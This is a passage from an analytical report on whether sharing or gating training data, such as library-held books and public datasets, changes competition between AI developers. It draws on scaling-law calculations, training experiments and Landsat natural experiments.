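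In this model, the firm that would create more value over time if it served every customer from now on wins the market, even if its rival has more data. Suppose that an incumbent has learned all it can, while an entrant with a better algorithm could eventually learn more. Serving customers for another year would greatly improve the entrant's product but not the incumbent's. The entrant may therefore accept larger losses now, win the market and keep it.

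A single firm still wins the market. In the basic version of the model, it is the firm that creates the most value, so a regulator has no inefficiency to correct. But customers may lose out, because as the leader learns more, its rival becomes a weaker alternative and the leader can keep more of the gains.

*Is knowledge power?* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021), written for a business audience, sets out the conditions a data advantage needs to last. The data must add a lot of value to the product, and more data must still do so when the firm already has plenty. The data must not go out of date quickly. Competitors must have no good substitute for it and no easy way to copy the improvements it leads to. What the firm learns from one customer must also help it serve others.

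A smart thermostat soon learns its owner's habits, so its maker gets little advantage from years of records. More data stays valuable for a driving system because rare events such as dust storms matter so much. Raising its accuracy from 90% to 99.99% takes far more data than reaching 90%, but that improvement may make the system safe enough to sell.

Speech recognition is the example closest to a shared training dataset. The software once had to be trained on each user's voice, which favoured companies with established customers. Developers then found ways to train it in advance on existing databases, and many companies could offer automated phone services and meeting transcripts. Public datasets and better algorithms both contributed to this change, and Hagiu and Wright do not separate their effects.

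This optimistic result depends on the entrant being able to pay for its early losses. The model leaves out fixed costs, but a developer of general models has to finance a training run before it has anything to sell. The result would also fail if every product had to be free, because customers would choose whichever was better today and the entrant could not make up for a worse product with a lower price. Customers may also stay with the incumbent if switching is costly and they expect everyone else to stay, even though they would all be better off moving.

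### How sharing affects the incentive to collect data

A firm that expects to receive a competitor's data has less reason to gather its own. Hagiu and Wright model an incumbent that has learned all it can and an entrant that would learn just as much from the same data. In each period, the incumbent may have to share its data with the entrant. The entrant therefore offers smaller discounts while it waits, which lets the incumbent charge more. Once the entrant has the data, the two firms compete more closely and customers benefit.

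The net effect of data sharing on customers depends on how good the entrant's product is apart from the data. If the entrant has little or no advantage, sharing makes customers better off. If it has a moderately large advantage, sharing can make them worse off, because the entrant would have offered large discounts without sharing. If its advantage is larger still, the entrant wins without the data and sharing makes no difference to customers. Total welfare never falls in the model, even when customers are worse off. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, describe the entrant's behaviour as free-riding.

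Prüfer and Schottmüller find that having to share data does not reduce a dominant firm's incentive to innovate. They treat user data as a free by-product of the service, so a firm keeps producing it even when others can see it. Jones and Tonetti make a similar assumption, but note that the driverless-car company Waymo has also built artificial towns to gather driving data. A company would probably build fewer of these if it had to give the results to its competitors. Cong analyses a model in which platforms invest in collecting data, and concludes that sharing alone cannot fully correct the tendency to collect too much or too little.

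The problem is most serious for new writing and research. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, and the people who produce it earn too little to continue. Most of the value goes to whoever has the capital to process information on a large scale. They propose that producers negotiate jointly with AI companies over payment and permitted uses, which they expect to reduce concentration. But the argument has a gap, because entrants would also have to pay the negotiated price and could afford it less easily than incumbents.

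Public-domain books raise a smaller version of the problem. The books already exist, so access terms can't discourage anyone from writing them, but somebody still has to pay for scanning. Google presumably wanted exclusivity clauses as part of its return for scanning library books, and libraries that refused them might have ended up with fewer scans. Once a library has scanned a book, the terms can affect only upkeep and future work.

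### A formula for data and compute

The models above say little about how much a language model improves with more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. From the results they fitted what became known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model they trained:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

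L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term falls as N grows, and the third falls as D grows. Ten times as much data cuts the third term roughly in half.

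Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. A combination between these extremes gives the lowest loss, and a developer that has enough text for that combination gains nothing from having more.

Suppose an entrant has 10²² FLOP of compute, about a hundredth of the amount estimated earlier for Motif 3, and an incumbent has 10²⁵, the European threshold for systemic risk. With unlimited text, the entrant would do best to train a model with about 5.2 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 2.14. The incumbent would do best with about 14 trillion tokens.

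Suppose a group of libraries releases a trillion tokens that neither developer has. Each developer trains the best model it can with the text available to it, using each token only once. The three cases below illustrate how data and compute interact and are not forecasts for real developers.

**Case A: only the entrant is short of text.** The entrant holds 50 billion tokens and the incumbent holds 10 trillion. With so little text, the entrant can use its compute only by training an oversized model of 33 billion parameters, which reaches a loss of 2.21. The release lowers the loss to 2.14, although the entrant uses less than a third of the new tokens. Without the new text, it would need about 30 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

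The incumbent's loss falls by less than 0.001, to about 1.85. The gap between the entrant's loss and the incumbent's narrows from 0.37 to 0.29. More text cannot help the entrant close the remaining gap, because the entrant now lacks the compute to use it.

In **Case B**, each developer holds only 50 billion tokens, as might happen if most websites closed their text to everyone. The incumbent's loss is 2.12, only slightly better than the entrant's 2.21, because having a thousand times as much compute helps little when the corpus is so small. After the release, the entrant again reaches 2.14, while the incumbent reaches 1.90. Both models improve, but the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.24.

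In Case C, the entrant is short of compute. It already holds 400 billion tokens, more than it can use well, so the release leaves its loss at 2.14. An incumbent with 10 trillion tokens also gains almost nothing.

These results depend on the entrant's compute budget. An entrant with 10²⁴ FLOP would do best training on about 4 trillion tokens, so it could use the whole release.

### What excluding the incumbent would change

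The library group could instead give the text only to the entrant. The table compares the gap in loss under the two rules.

| Case | Gap before | Gap after open release | Gap if only the entrant gets the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the entrant is short of text | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| B: both are short of text | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| C: the entrant is short of compute | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

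When the incumbent already has plenty of text, restricting access to the shared dataset achieves almost nothing. Open access is then the better choice because it needs no admission checks.

When both developers are short of text, the gate almost closes the gap between them, but only by holding the incumbent back. The entrant's loss is 2.14 under either rule, while the best model in the field, the incumbent's, would have a loss of 2.12 instead of 1.90. Someone who cares mainly about concentration might accept this tradeoff, but someone who wants better models for users probably would not.

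In the third case, the gate cannot help the entrant, but it could keep the gap between them from growing if the incumbent had less text. If the incumbent also held only 400 billion tokens, open release would reduce its model's loss from 1.94 to 1.89, while the entrant would gain nothing.

The gate does not improve the entrant's model in any of these examples, because both rules give the entrant the same trillion tokens. A gate can improve the model if it makes the collection larger and the entrant has enough compute to train on the additional text.

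### Corrections to the formula and repeated text

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the formula fitted it poorly. Their revised formula, L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, lowers the amount of text that the entrant can use well to about 180 billion tokens.

With the revised formula, the release reduces the entrant's loss from 2.18 to 2.14 in case A, about half the earlier improvement, and leaves the incumbent's at 1.91. In case B, the incumbent's loss falls from 2.08 to 1.93, so the gap still widens. The entrant in case C still gains nothing. The direction of each result is therefore more reliable than its size. Both formulas are also extrapolated far beyond the original experiments, which used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens.

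The assumption that developers use each token only once matters more. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition helped less and less. If four passes over 50 billion tokens count as 200 billion new ones, the entrant in case A can reach a loss of about 2.14 before the libraries release anything. The shared trillion tokens would then lower its loss by about 0.01 or less.

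The case for open release as a way to narrow the gap is therefore weaker than the original calculation suggests. It still applies to an entrant with very little text. For example, an entrant with 10 billion tokens would have a loss of about 2.23 after four passes, and the release would lower it to 2.14. In case B, the release still widens the gap if both the entrant and the incumbent repeat text. It reduces the incumbent's loss from about 1.99 to 1.86 and hardly improves the entrant's.

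### What the loss leaves out

Loss is an average over many tokens, so it is a poor measure of particular skills, which can depend on a small part of the corpus, as school mathematics did in the MixtureVitae experiments. An incumbent with 10 trillion tokens of web text might similarly gain a lot from old Estonian books, even if its average loss hardly changed. Open release would then help it more than the calculation for case A implies. The entrant might also gain more than its loss suggests if the books covered subjects that its own text did not.

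The formula also leaves out what happens after pretraining and what it costs to run the model. In case B, the incumbent starts with a model of about 33 trillion parameters, which would be extremely expensive to run for customers. An entrant may not need to pretrain a model, because it could adapt an open-weight model or use distillation. Either option would make its shortage of data matter less than it does in the example.

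A difference in loss does not translate directly into market share. If customers all want the best model, a small gap could give the leader most of the market, but if a cheaper model is good enough for most tasks, a larger gap might matter little. User data could then change the gap again. In case A, the incumbent would probably still attract more users after the release, and under Prüfer and Schottmüller's assumptions, data from those users, which the libraries do not have, would help it extend its lead.

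## Training experiments: how much restricted data adds to a model

To test whether restricted text such as medical journals would improve a model's answers about medicine, researchers train two models that differ only in whether their training data included that text, then give both the same tests. Developers cannot learn this from average loss. These experiments address the second step from access terms to concentration, which is how data affects what a model can do. Their results vary partly because the researchers withheld different kinds of text. One team left out all text without an open licence, another left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, and a Norwegian team left out books and newspapers that publishers control.

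### Openly licensed text alone

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, applied the strictest rule. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, including commercial use. They also avoided sources where someone other than the copyright holder might have attached the licence. Only a small fraction of the open web met these conditions. The resulting collection, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, contains many patents, court decisions and research papers and a lot of computer code, but few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport.

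The team first trained otherwise identical models on the Common Pile and several other collections, using 1.7 billion parameters and 28 billion tokens for each. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three other openly licensed collections, including Common Corpus, on every test. The tests were in English, which put Common Corpus at a disadvantage because it contains much less English. The model trained on FineWeb, which includes web pages whatever their licence, did best on most tests. The effect of using only openly licensed data depended on the skill being tested. The Common Pile model won on school science and on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, but fell well behind on everyday common sense.

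Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, the first on 1 trillion tokens and the second on 2 trillion. Training the first took about 4 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule. That model beat earlier ones with the same number of parameters and training tokens, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and had a wide lead in coding. The second was competitive with Llama 2.

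The rival models dated from 2023 and 2024, so Kandpal and colleagues could use newer training methods. Their result shows that openly licensed text is enough for a model of roughly 2023 standard, but it does not isolate the effect of the licences. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests, but they used it only as a reference point because its training budget was so much larger. A developer trying to build a leading model would need a similar budget and would run out of openly licensed text long before using it up.

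### Websites that opt out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, studied a much milder restriction. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers from at least one of 11 organisations by January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. They define the "data compliance gap" as the difference in test scores between a model trained on the full collection and one trained on what remains.

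Excluding restricted data made almost no difference to general knowledge in models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. On average across ten tests, the model trained on all the data scored 42.5%, and the one trained without opted-out data scored 42.8%. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6%.

Of the first two models, the compliant one comes out ahead only because it scored 5.3 points higher on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on all the data leads by about 0.3 points. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a real difference would be hard to detect with models of this size. They scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and about 20% on a common-sense test where guessing gives 20%.

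Compliance did lower scores on factual questions that draw on tables and lists, and on those that contain claims altered to mislead the model.

Fan and colleagues took a compliant model late in its training and restored the blocked sites from one field at a time: news, medicine, or mathematics and science. Only the medical sites brought a consistent gain. After 1.7 trillion tokens, restoring them raised the score on questions from biomedical research papers from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

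The medical result may reflect the amount of text rather than its subject, however. The medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science. The effect of longer training is also unclear. In a run of only 100 billion tokens, the medical sites did not improve results on the biomedical questions, which suggests that the benefit appears only with longer training. But Fan and colleagues report that the gap on a wider set of factual tests shrank with longer training.

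Much of the blocked content also stayed in the compliant collection, because other sites had republished it. Removing the blocked sites reduced the share of documents that had a run of 50 words in common with *New York Times* articles only from 0.35% to 0.27%. The experiment therefore measures how much a model loses when its developer obeys crawler rules, which is less than it would lose without the content altogether. A gated archive that nobody has ever posted online would have no such copies, so withholding it could matter more.

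### Norwegian books and newspapers

The Norwegian experiment comes closest to the library proposals. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. After publishers complained about AI training in 2023, the culture ministry asked the library for evidence to help design a payment scheme for authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the 17 models that resulted, each with 7 billion parameters.

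The team built a base dataset of 40 billion words and an extended one of 82 billion, which added the publishers' books and newspapers. It trained one model from scratch on each dataset for about 256 billion tokens, or roughly three passes over the base dataset and two over the extended one. To compare types of text, the team then trained copies of the base model for about 40 billion more tokens on different parts of the publishers' material. The table shows the average change across 28 tasks.

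| Publishers' text used | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| All of it, from the start | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.5% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction books | −1.4% |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because both models had the same amount of training. Even there, the publishers' material made up only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words, and the team also added foreign-language text to keep the mix of languages constant. In the other rows, some of the gain may come from the additional training. Fiction lowered the average despite that training, although it made the model's writing more varied. De la Rosa and colleagues point out that the tests did not cover creative writing or the understanding of plots, so they may have missed what novels contribute.

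Most of the benefit disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on English, and continued training it on each dataset. The two resulting models performed very similarly, and the team did not test whether the remaining difference was statistically significant. Mistral's unpublished training data may already include similar text, or a model that has had enough training may gain little from any more. Either way, an entrant that builds on somebody else's weights would gain little from the gated books, while one that trains from scratch would gain more. Fine-tuning on nearly 5,000 written instructions also seemed to narrow the difference between the base and extended models.

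The team had intended to release the base models freely, but some rights holders saw the results and demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering part of the base dataset. The team removed about 1 billion words of newspaper text and released models trained on the remaining data. These models performed about as well as the original base models.

### How far open-data models are from the front

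A few developers publish their training data along with their models, but their standards differ. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, trained its OLMo 3 models on Dolma 3, a downloadable collection of six trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers and code. Anyone can inspect the collection, but the writers did not necessarily give permission for their work to be used. Kandpal and colleagues note that the licence on an earlier version of Dolma covers the collection but not the documents in it.

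Apertus, a Swiss public project, has tighter data rules than OLMo 3. It excludes material under restrictive licences and applies websites' current opt-outs to older copies of their pages, which removed more text in English than in other languages (Hernández-Cano et al., *Apertus*, 2025). Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* nevertheless gives both the same top score, 89 out of 100.

When OLMo 3 was released in 2025, it performed close to the level of some open-weight models of its size. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* lists scores for the 32-billion-parameter version, which writes out its reasoning before answering. It scored 72.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, but trailed Qwen 3 on graduate-level science questions, with 58.1% against 67.3%.

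The first version of Apertus, released in September 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on about 2 trillion more. Its training used roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, about 170 times as much as the shorter Comma run. The next table compares it with two other fully open models and two open-weight models whose developers do not publish their data. All scores are percentages, and the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first.

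| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B (open data) | OLMo 3.1 32B (open data) | K2-V2 70B (open data) | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Academic subjects, many languages | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 |

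K2-V2 is closer to Qwen3.5 than to Apertus on four of the five tests, even though K2-V2 and Apertus are the same size and both have open data. Publishing the data therefore does not limit a model to Apertus's scores. Before fine-tuning, however, the fully open models look more alike. Xu and colleagues tested the factual knowledge of five of them, with between 22 and 70 billion parameters. The five models averaged between 47% and 52%, while Qwen3.5 averaged 68%. K2-V2 evidently caught up mostly in the later stage of training.

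Restricted data might explain the earlier gap, but so might more compute or better preparation of the text. Outsiders cannot separate these causes without knowing what Qwen's developers used. This kind of information is often missing. According to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires.

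Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B are mid-sized models well behind the best. Tech.eu reported that in spring 2026 the best closed model scored 60 on the measure Mozilla used, and the best open models scored 54. Models with open data are even further behind.

In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. This is one person's judgement, and it does not show how much of the gap was due to data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that giving up some data does affect performance. The article also mentions the need for more computing capacity, investment and rounds of training.

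Apertus does best in the languages its developers weighted more heavily. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English. Before fine-tuning, the larger Apertus model averaged 52.3% on multilingual tests, while Qwen3.5 27B, with less than half as many parameters, averaged 53.6%. A public collection may therefore help most in languages where commercial developers have made less effort, which is also where the European library proposals have the most to offer.

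### FlexOlmo: training without handing over the data

An owner can also let others benefit from its data without releasing it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, developed a way for several owners to train parts of one model separately. It uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several modules and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token. The method has five steps:

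1. A coordinator trains an ordinary model on public text and publishes it. Ai2's had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens.
2. Each data owner downloads the model and adds a second module beside the original one in every layer. The two start out identical.
3. The owner freezes the original modules and trains only the new ones on its own data, for 50 billion tokens. Every owner trains alongside the same frozen modules, so the new ones learn to work with those and, indirectly, with each other.
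4. The owner also trains a list of numbers that tells the router which kinds of text its modules suit.
5. The owner hands over the modules and the list, and keeps the data. The coordinator joins all the contributions into one model without further training.

If an owner later withdraws, its modules are deleted. When Shi and colleagues removed the news modules, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Step 3 is essential. When owners trained without the frozen modules, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above that of the public model alone.

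Shi and colleagues combined the public model with modules for seven fields, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token. The paper's abstract gives an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but in its main table the average rises from 42.4 to 52.4, an improvement of about 24%. Half of that rise comes from mathematics and code, which the public model could barely do. Across the other nine scores, the average gain was about 6 points. The combined model also had more parameters and more training than the public one, so the gain cannot be attributed to the restricted data alone.

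A smaller experiment gives a better idea of how much performance is lost by keeping the datasets separate. It compared FlexOlmo, trained on public text and three closed sets, with a model trained in the ordinary way on all the data together.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, with the owners' data kept apart | 47.8 |
| All data together, same compute as FlexOlmo but half the data | 46.3 |
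| All data together, twice the compute | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of the gain that came from pooling all the data, with half the compute.

The modules can still leak their training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether it completed them almost word for word. It did so for 0.7% of them, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the same documents and 0.1% for a model never trained on them. They consider this acceptable for data owners who can tolerate a little leakage. For private records, they recommend differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about its data.

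A library could afford this method. Ai2 trained the public model on 512 processors in three days. At that rate, training on 50 billion tokens would take roughly 2,000 processor-hours, or perhaps twice that because the library would have to run two sets of modules. It would also need staff who could manage the training.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the closed sets were mostly simulated, because Ai2 already had all of the text and treated it as if it belonged to different owners. Real hospitals or publishers might have messier data and less skill. The modules also work only with the public model they were trained beside, so a frontier developer could not simply add them to its own much larger model. This might make the method more useful to entrants than to incumbents. However, the owners would still have to decide who could use the combined model and on what terms.

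### Pooled data from robots

Robotics can test whether broader data helps in a field where developers cannot get most of the data they need by crawling the web. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration among 21 institutions, pooled more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot carrying out tasks. It tested whether a model could learn from one robot's experience how to control another.

How much the pooled data helped depended on how much data a laboratory already had. A model trained on the pool beat the laboratories' own methods on four of the five small datasets. When a laboratory had a large dataset, the same model did no better than one trained on that dataset alone, and only a much bigger model gained from the pool. This resembles economic theory's prediction that newcomers with little data gain most from sharing, while those with plenty need more compute to benefit.

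In 2024 a mainly academic team used about 970,000 of the recordings to train OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters built on Meta's Llama 2. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of Google's closed RT-2-X, which had 55 billion parameters. Shared recordings and open weights had let outsiders overtake a large company's model within a year. The recordings come from many kinds of robots but cover a narrower range of tasks. According to *A tutorial note on collecting simulated data for vision-language-action models* (2025), picking things up and putting them down makes up 60% of the demonstrations.

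### Repeated and synthetic text as substitutes

A developer without access to restricted text can get more training out of the text it has by repeating it, but repetition cannot add subjects that the text does not cover. Earlier research had found that four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text. Kandpal and colleagues went well beyond that in the longer Comma run, where they used the shorter run's mixture twice, so the model trained on some sources 16 times. It still performed about as well as Llama 2, although the team thought a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better.

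Synthetic text, written by another model, can add new material. Xu and colleagues tested one kind, the step-by-step reasoning that larger models write before an answer. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on 7.4 million conversations, once with this reasoning and once without. Including the reasoning raised scores on mathematics tests by 7 to 18 points, though part of that gain comes from the extra calculation the model does when it reasons before answering. It also lowered scores on two tests of following instructions by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the model's attempts at reasoning got stuck in repetition.

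This is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output, and it weakens the link between access to data and ability. Some of the reasoning text used to train Apertus came from Alibaba's Qwen models, so Apertus may have gained indirectly from any restricted text in Qwen's unpublished training data. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text from the Common Pile because it is legally unsettled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed work can be openly licensed. A strict licensing rule therefore excludes both the original text and its most obvious substitute. The MixtureVitae results for school mathematics suggest that this could matter a lot.

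### From small models to frontier models

Small experiments are good at detecting large differences in what a corpus contains. If one model's training text has hardly any mathematics and another's has plenty, 100 billion tokens are enough to show the effect. Small experiments are much worse at measuring the value of a few hundred thousand specialist articles, for two reasons.

Small training runs rarely run out of text. Fan and colleagues' compliant collection held 4.5 trillion tokens, so a run of 100 billion used only about 2% of it. Losing the blocked sites changed which pages the model trained on, but not how many. A frontier developer needs tens of trillions of tokens, so losing those sites would leave it with less to train on. But the scaling formula implies that an 8% cut from 14 trillion tokens would raise loss by only about 0.002, so the content of the blocked sites probably matters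 more than the amount of text on them.

Small models also learn few rare facts. Fan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to write 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions based on *New York Times* articles. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% when trained on all the data and 27.5% when trained without the data covered by opt-outs. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8% without being shown the articles. It may have learned the answers from the newspaper or from other reports of the same events, but it had clearly absorbed far more detail. A gap of one or two points in a small model could grow in a large one that can make full use of the text, or shrink if the large model has learned the same facts from other sources.

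The Norwegian results and the wide range of scores among fully open models point to another limit of the experiments. Most compare models soon after pretraining, but customers use them after fine-tuning, which can narrow a difference or create a new one. The teams also lacked a large developer's records of users' conversations, so the experiments cannot show whether an entrant could match an incumbent without such records.

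## Natural experiments: who gains when access to data changes

Training experiments compare models, so they cannot show which firms or researchers would use a dataset if its terms changed. Comparing people with and without access doesn't help much either, because those with access usually had more money and skill to begin with. Natural experiments avoid this problem when the change in access has nothing to do with the users, as when a satellite's tape recorder breaks. The studies below mostly test how terms affect who gets data, and some also measure how newcomers and established users divided the gains. Only one is about AI firms, and none is about general models.

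Several studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a region gets a satellite map, and gold discoveries there rise from two a decade to five. In a similar region without a map, they rise from two to three, perhaps because the price of gold went up. The mapped region would probably have had that one extra discovery anyway, so the estimated effect of the map is two discoveries a decade, not three. The method works only if discoveries in both regions would have followed the same trend without the map. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the trends were the same before the map became available.

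### Gold discoveries after satellite mapping

Landsat is an American government programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. NASA designed it with farming in mind, but geologists found that its images showed large faults in the rock, where gold often lies. NASA wanted to cover all the world's land, but the satellites' tape recorders wore out early and clouds spoiled many images, so some places had a usable map in 1972 and others waited for years.

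*The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015) divides the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each the size of one satellite image, and records significant gold discoveries in them between 1950 and 1990. It compares blocks that already had a clear image with blocks still waiting for one. This supports a causal claim because how long a block waited did not depend on its mining prospects. Programme managers told Nagaraj that they had kept mining companies out of the planning, and blocks mapped early and late had similar records of discovery before the satellites flew.

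In an average year, explorers reported a discovery in 0.19% of blocks. A clear image raised that rate by about 0.16 percentage points, usually after about seven years. A second method, based on how cloudy each block normally is, gave an effect more than six times as large. Nagaraj concedes that the second method may therefore be unsuitable, so the smaller estimate is safer.

*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj 2022), the published version, reports that mapping nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries and raised new entrants' share of them from about 10% to 25%. The entrants are "juniors", small companies with little or no revenue that sell shares to pay for exploration. The incumbents are "seniors", most of which already run mines.

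According to the working paper, mapping added about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance that a junior would find gold in a block, and about 0.12 points to the chance that a senior would. Seniors therefore made three quarters of the additional discoveries. But juniors had found very little before, so their increase was 5.8 times their earlier rate, compared with 1.7 times for seniors. In this version, 25% is the juniors' share of the additional discoveries only. Adding the gains to the earlier rates gives juniors about a fifth of all discoveries in mapped blocks.

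Whether the industry became less concentrated depends on the measure. The juniors' share roughly doubled, but the seniors' lead in the number of discoveries also grew. In the earlier calculations, open release similarly widened the gap between two developers who were both short of text.

Juniors probably gained more in relative terms because they had fewer alternatives. Seniors could pay for aerial surveys, while juniors depended on public information and their founders' knowledge. Landsat images were close to open access, since each cost between $10 and $50 and the government had to sell them to anyone who asked, in any country. But nobody had Landsat data for unmapped blocks, so the study compares widely available data with no data. It cannot show whether juniors would have done better if the government had refused to sell images to seniors.

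Juniors also needed favourable conditions to benefit. Nagaraj used a survey of mining executives to rank regions by how well their laws and policies supported mining. In the best third of regions, the juniors' gain was 15 times their earlier rate, compared with 6.6 times for seniors. In the worst third, seniors still gained, but juniors made fewer discoveries than before, possibly because they had moved their searches to regions with better conditions. The survey dates from 2014, decades after the discoveries, so the ranking is only a rough guide to conditions at the time.

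Exploration cost far more than the images did. Early prospecting costs about $2 million a year for each project and advanced exploration about $5 million, while opening a mine can cost more than $1.5 billion. Junior firms only explore, so they could make a valuable discovery without paying to open a mine.

By comparison, training a general model with 10²⁵ FLOP would take an H100 chip about 7 million hours at 40% of its peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, several times as much as an exploration project. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about as much as the mine.

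The map also saved explorers money by helping them rule out unpromising ground, but a shared corpus saves compute only for developers that have very little text. The gold result is therefore better evidence about small or specialised models, which a start-up can afford to train, than about frontier models.

### Cheaper images for scientists

In 1985 the American government handed Landsat to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study looked at three places at two points in time, so after the change its six images cost $15,000 instead of $26,400, or nothing if a colleague already had them.

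*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) measured the effect on about 24,000 scientific papers, again using accidents of coverage. Because cheaper images make little difference to research on a place that the satellites have hardly photographed, any effect of the new terms should have been largest for places with many good images from before 1985. The number of papers about these places rose by a factor of three compared with poorly covered places, and the number of highly cited papers rose by a factor of six. The chance that a place would feature in any paper in a given year rose by about half.

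Environmental science was growing anyway in the 1990s, especially in China. Nagaraj and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without Chinese locations and also compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science. The effect remained in both cases.

Most of the growth came from scientists with fewer resources. Papers from universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world increased more than papers from the top 50, and papers from lower-income countries increased more than papers from rich ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

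Newcomers also worked on different things. Nagaraj and colleagues compared papers after 1995 with and without at least one author who had used Landsat in the commercial period.

| After 1995 | Papers by newcomers | Papers with an experienced author |
|---|---|---|
| Places studied for the first time | 3,982 | 1,965 |
| New words per abstract | 2.49 | 1.73 |

Newcomers wrote more papers in total, and each of their papers was 15% more likely to introduce a new place. They tended to study places closer to home. Outside the United States, the average distance between authors and newly studied places was 3,196 km. It would have been 5,799 km if experienced users had studied the same places.

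Nagaraj and colleagues call their estimates for the places studied descriptive, not causal. Some of the newcomers would probably have arrived without the new terms, because poorer countries were training more scientists and spending more on research. The evidence that easier access increased the amount of research is therefore stronger than the evidence that it broadened the range of places studied.

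The study cannot separate the effects of the price cut and the permission to share, because both came in 1995. The distinction matters for a shared training dataset, because every user still has to pay after a 43% discount, while permission to share freely lets a whole field use one purchased copy. Images became free in 2008. *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications* describes exponential growth in their use after that, but the trend alone cannot show how much of the growth was due to the price.

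This result should apply best where data is a large part of a developer's costs, as it is for copyrighted books. At the $5,000 per title in the HarperCollins deal, 100,000 books would cost $500 million, which few start-ups could pay. Those books would contain only about 25 billion tokens if they were as long as the volumes in Harvard's collection. A lower price or a right to share the books could change who gets them. Public-domain text already costs little or nothing in several of the proposals, so compute and skilled staff are more likely to limit a new entrant.

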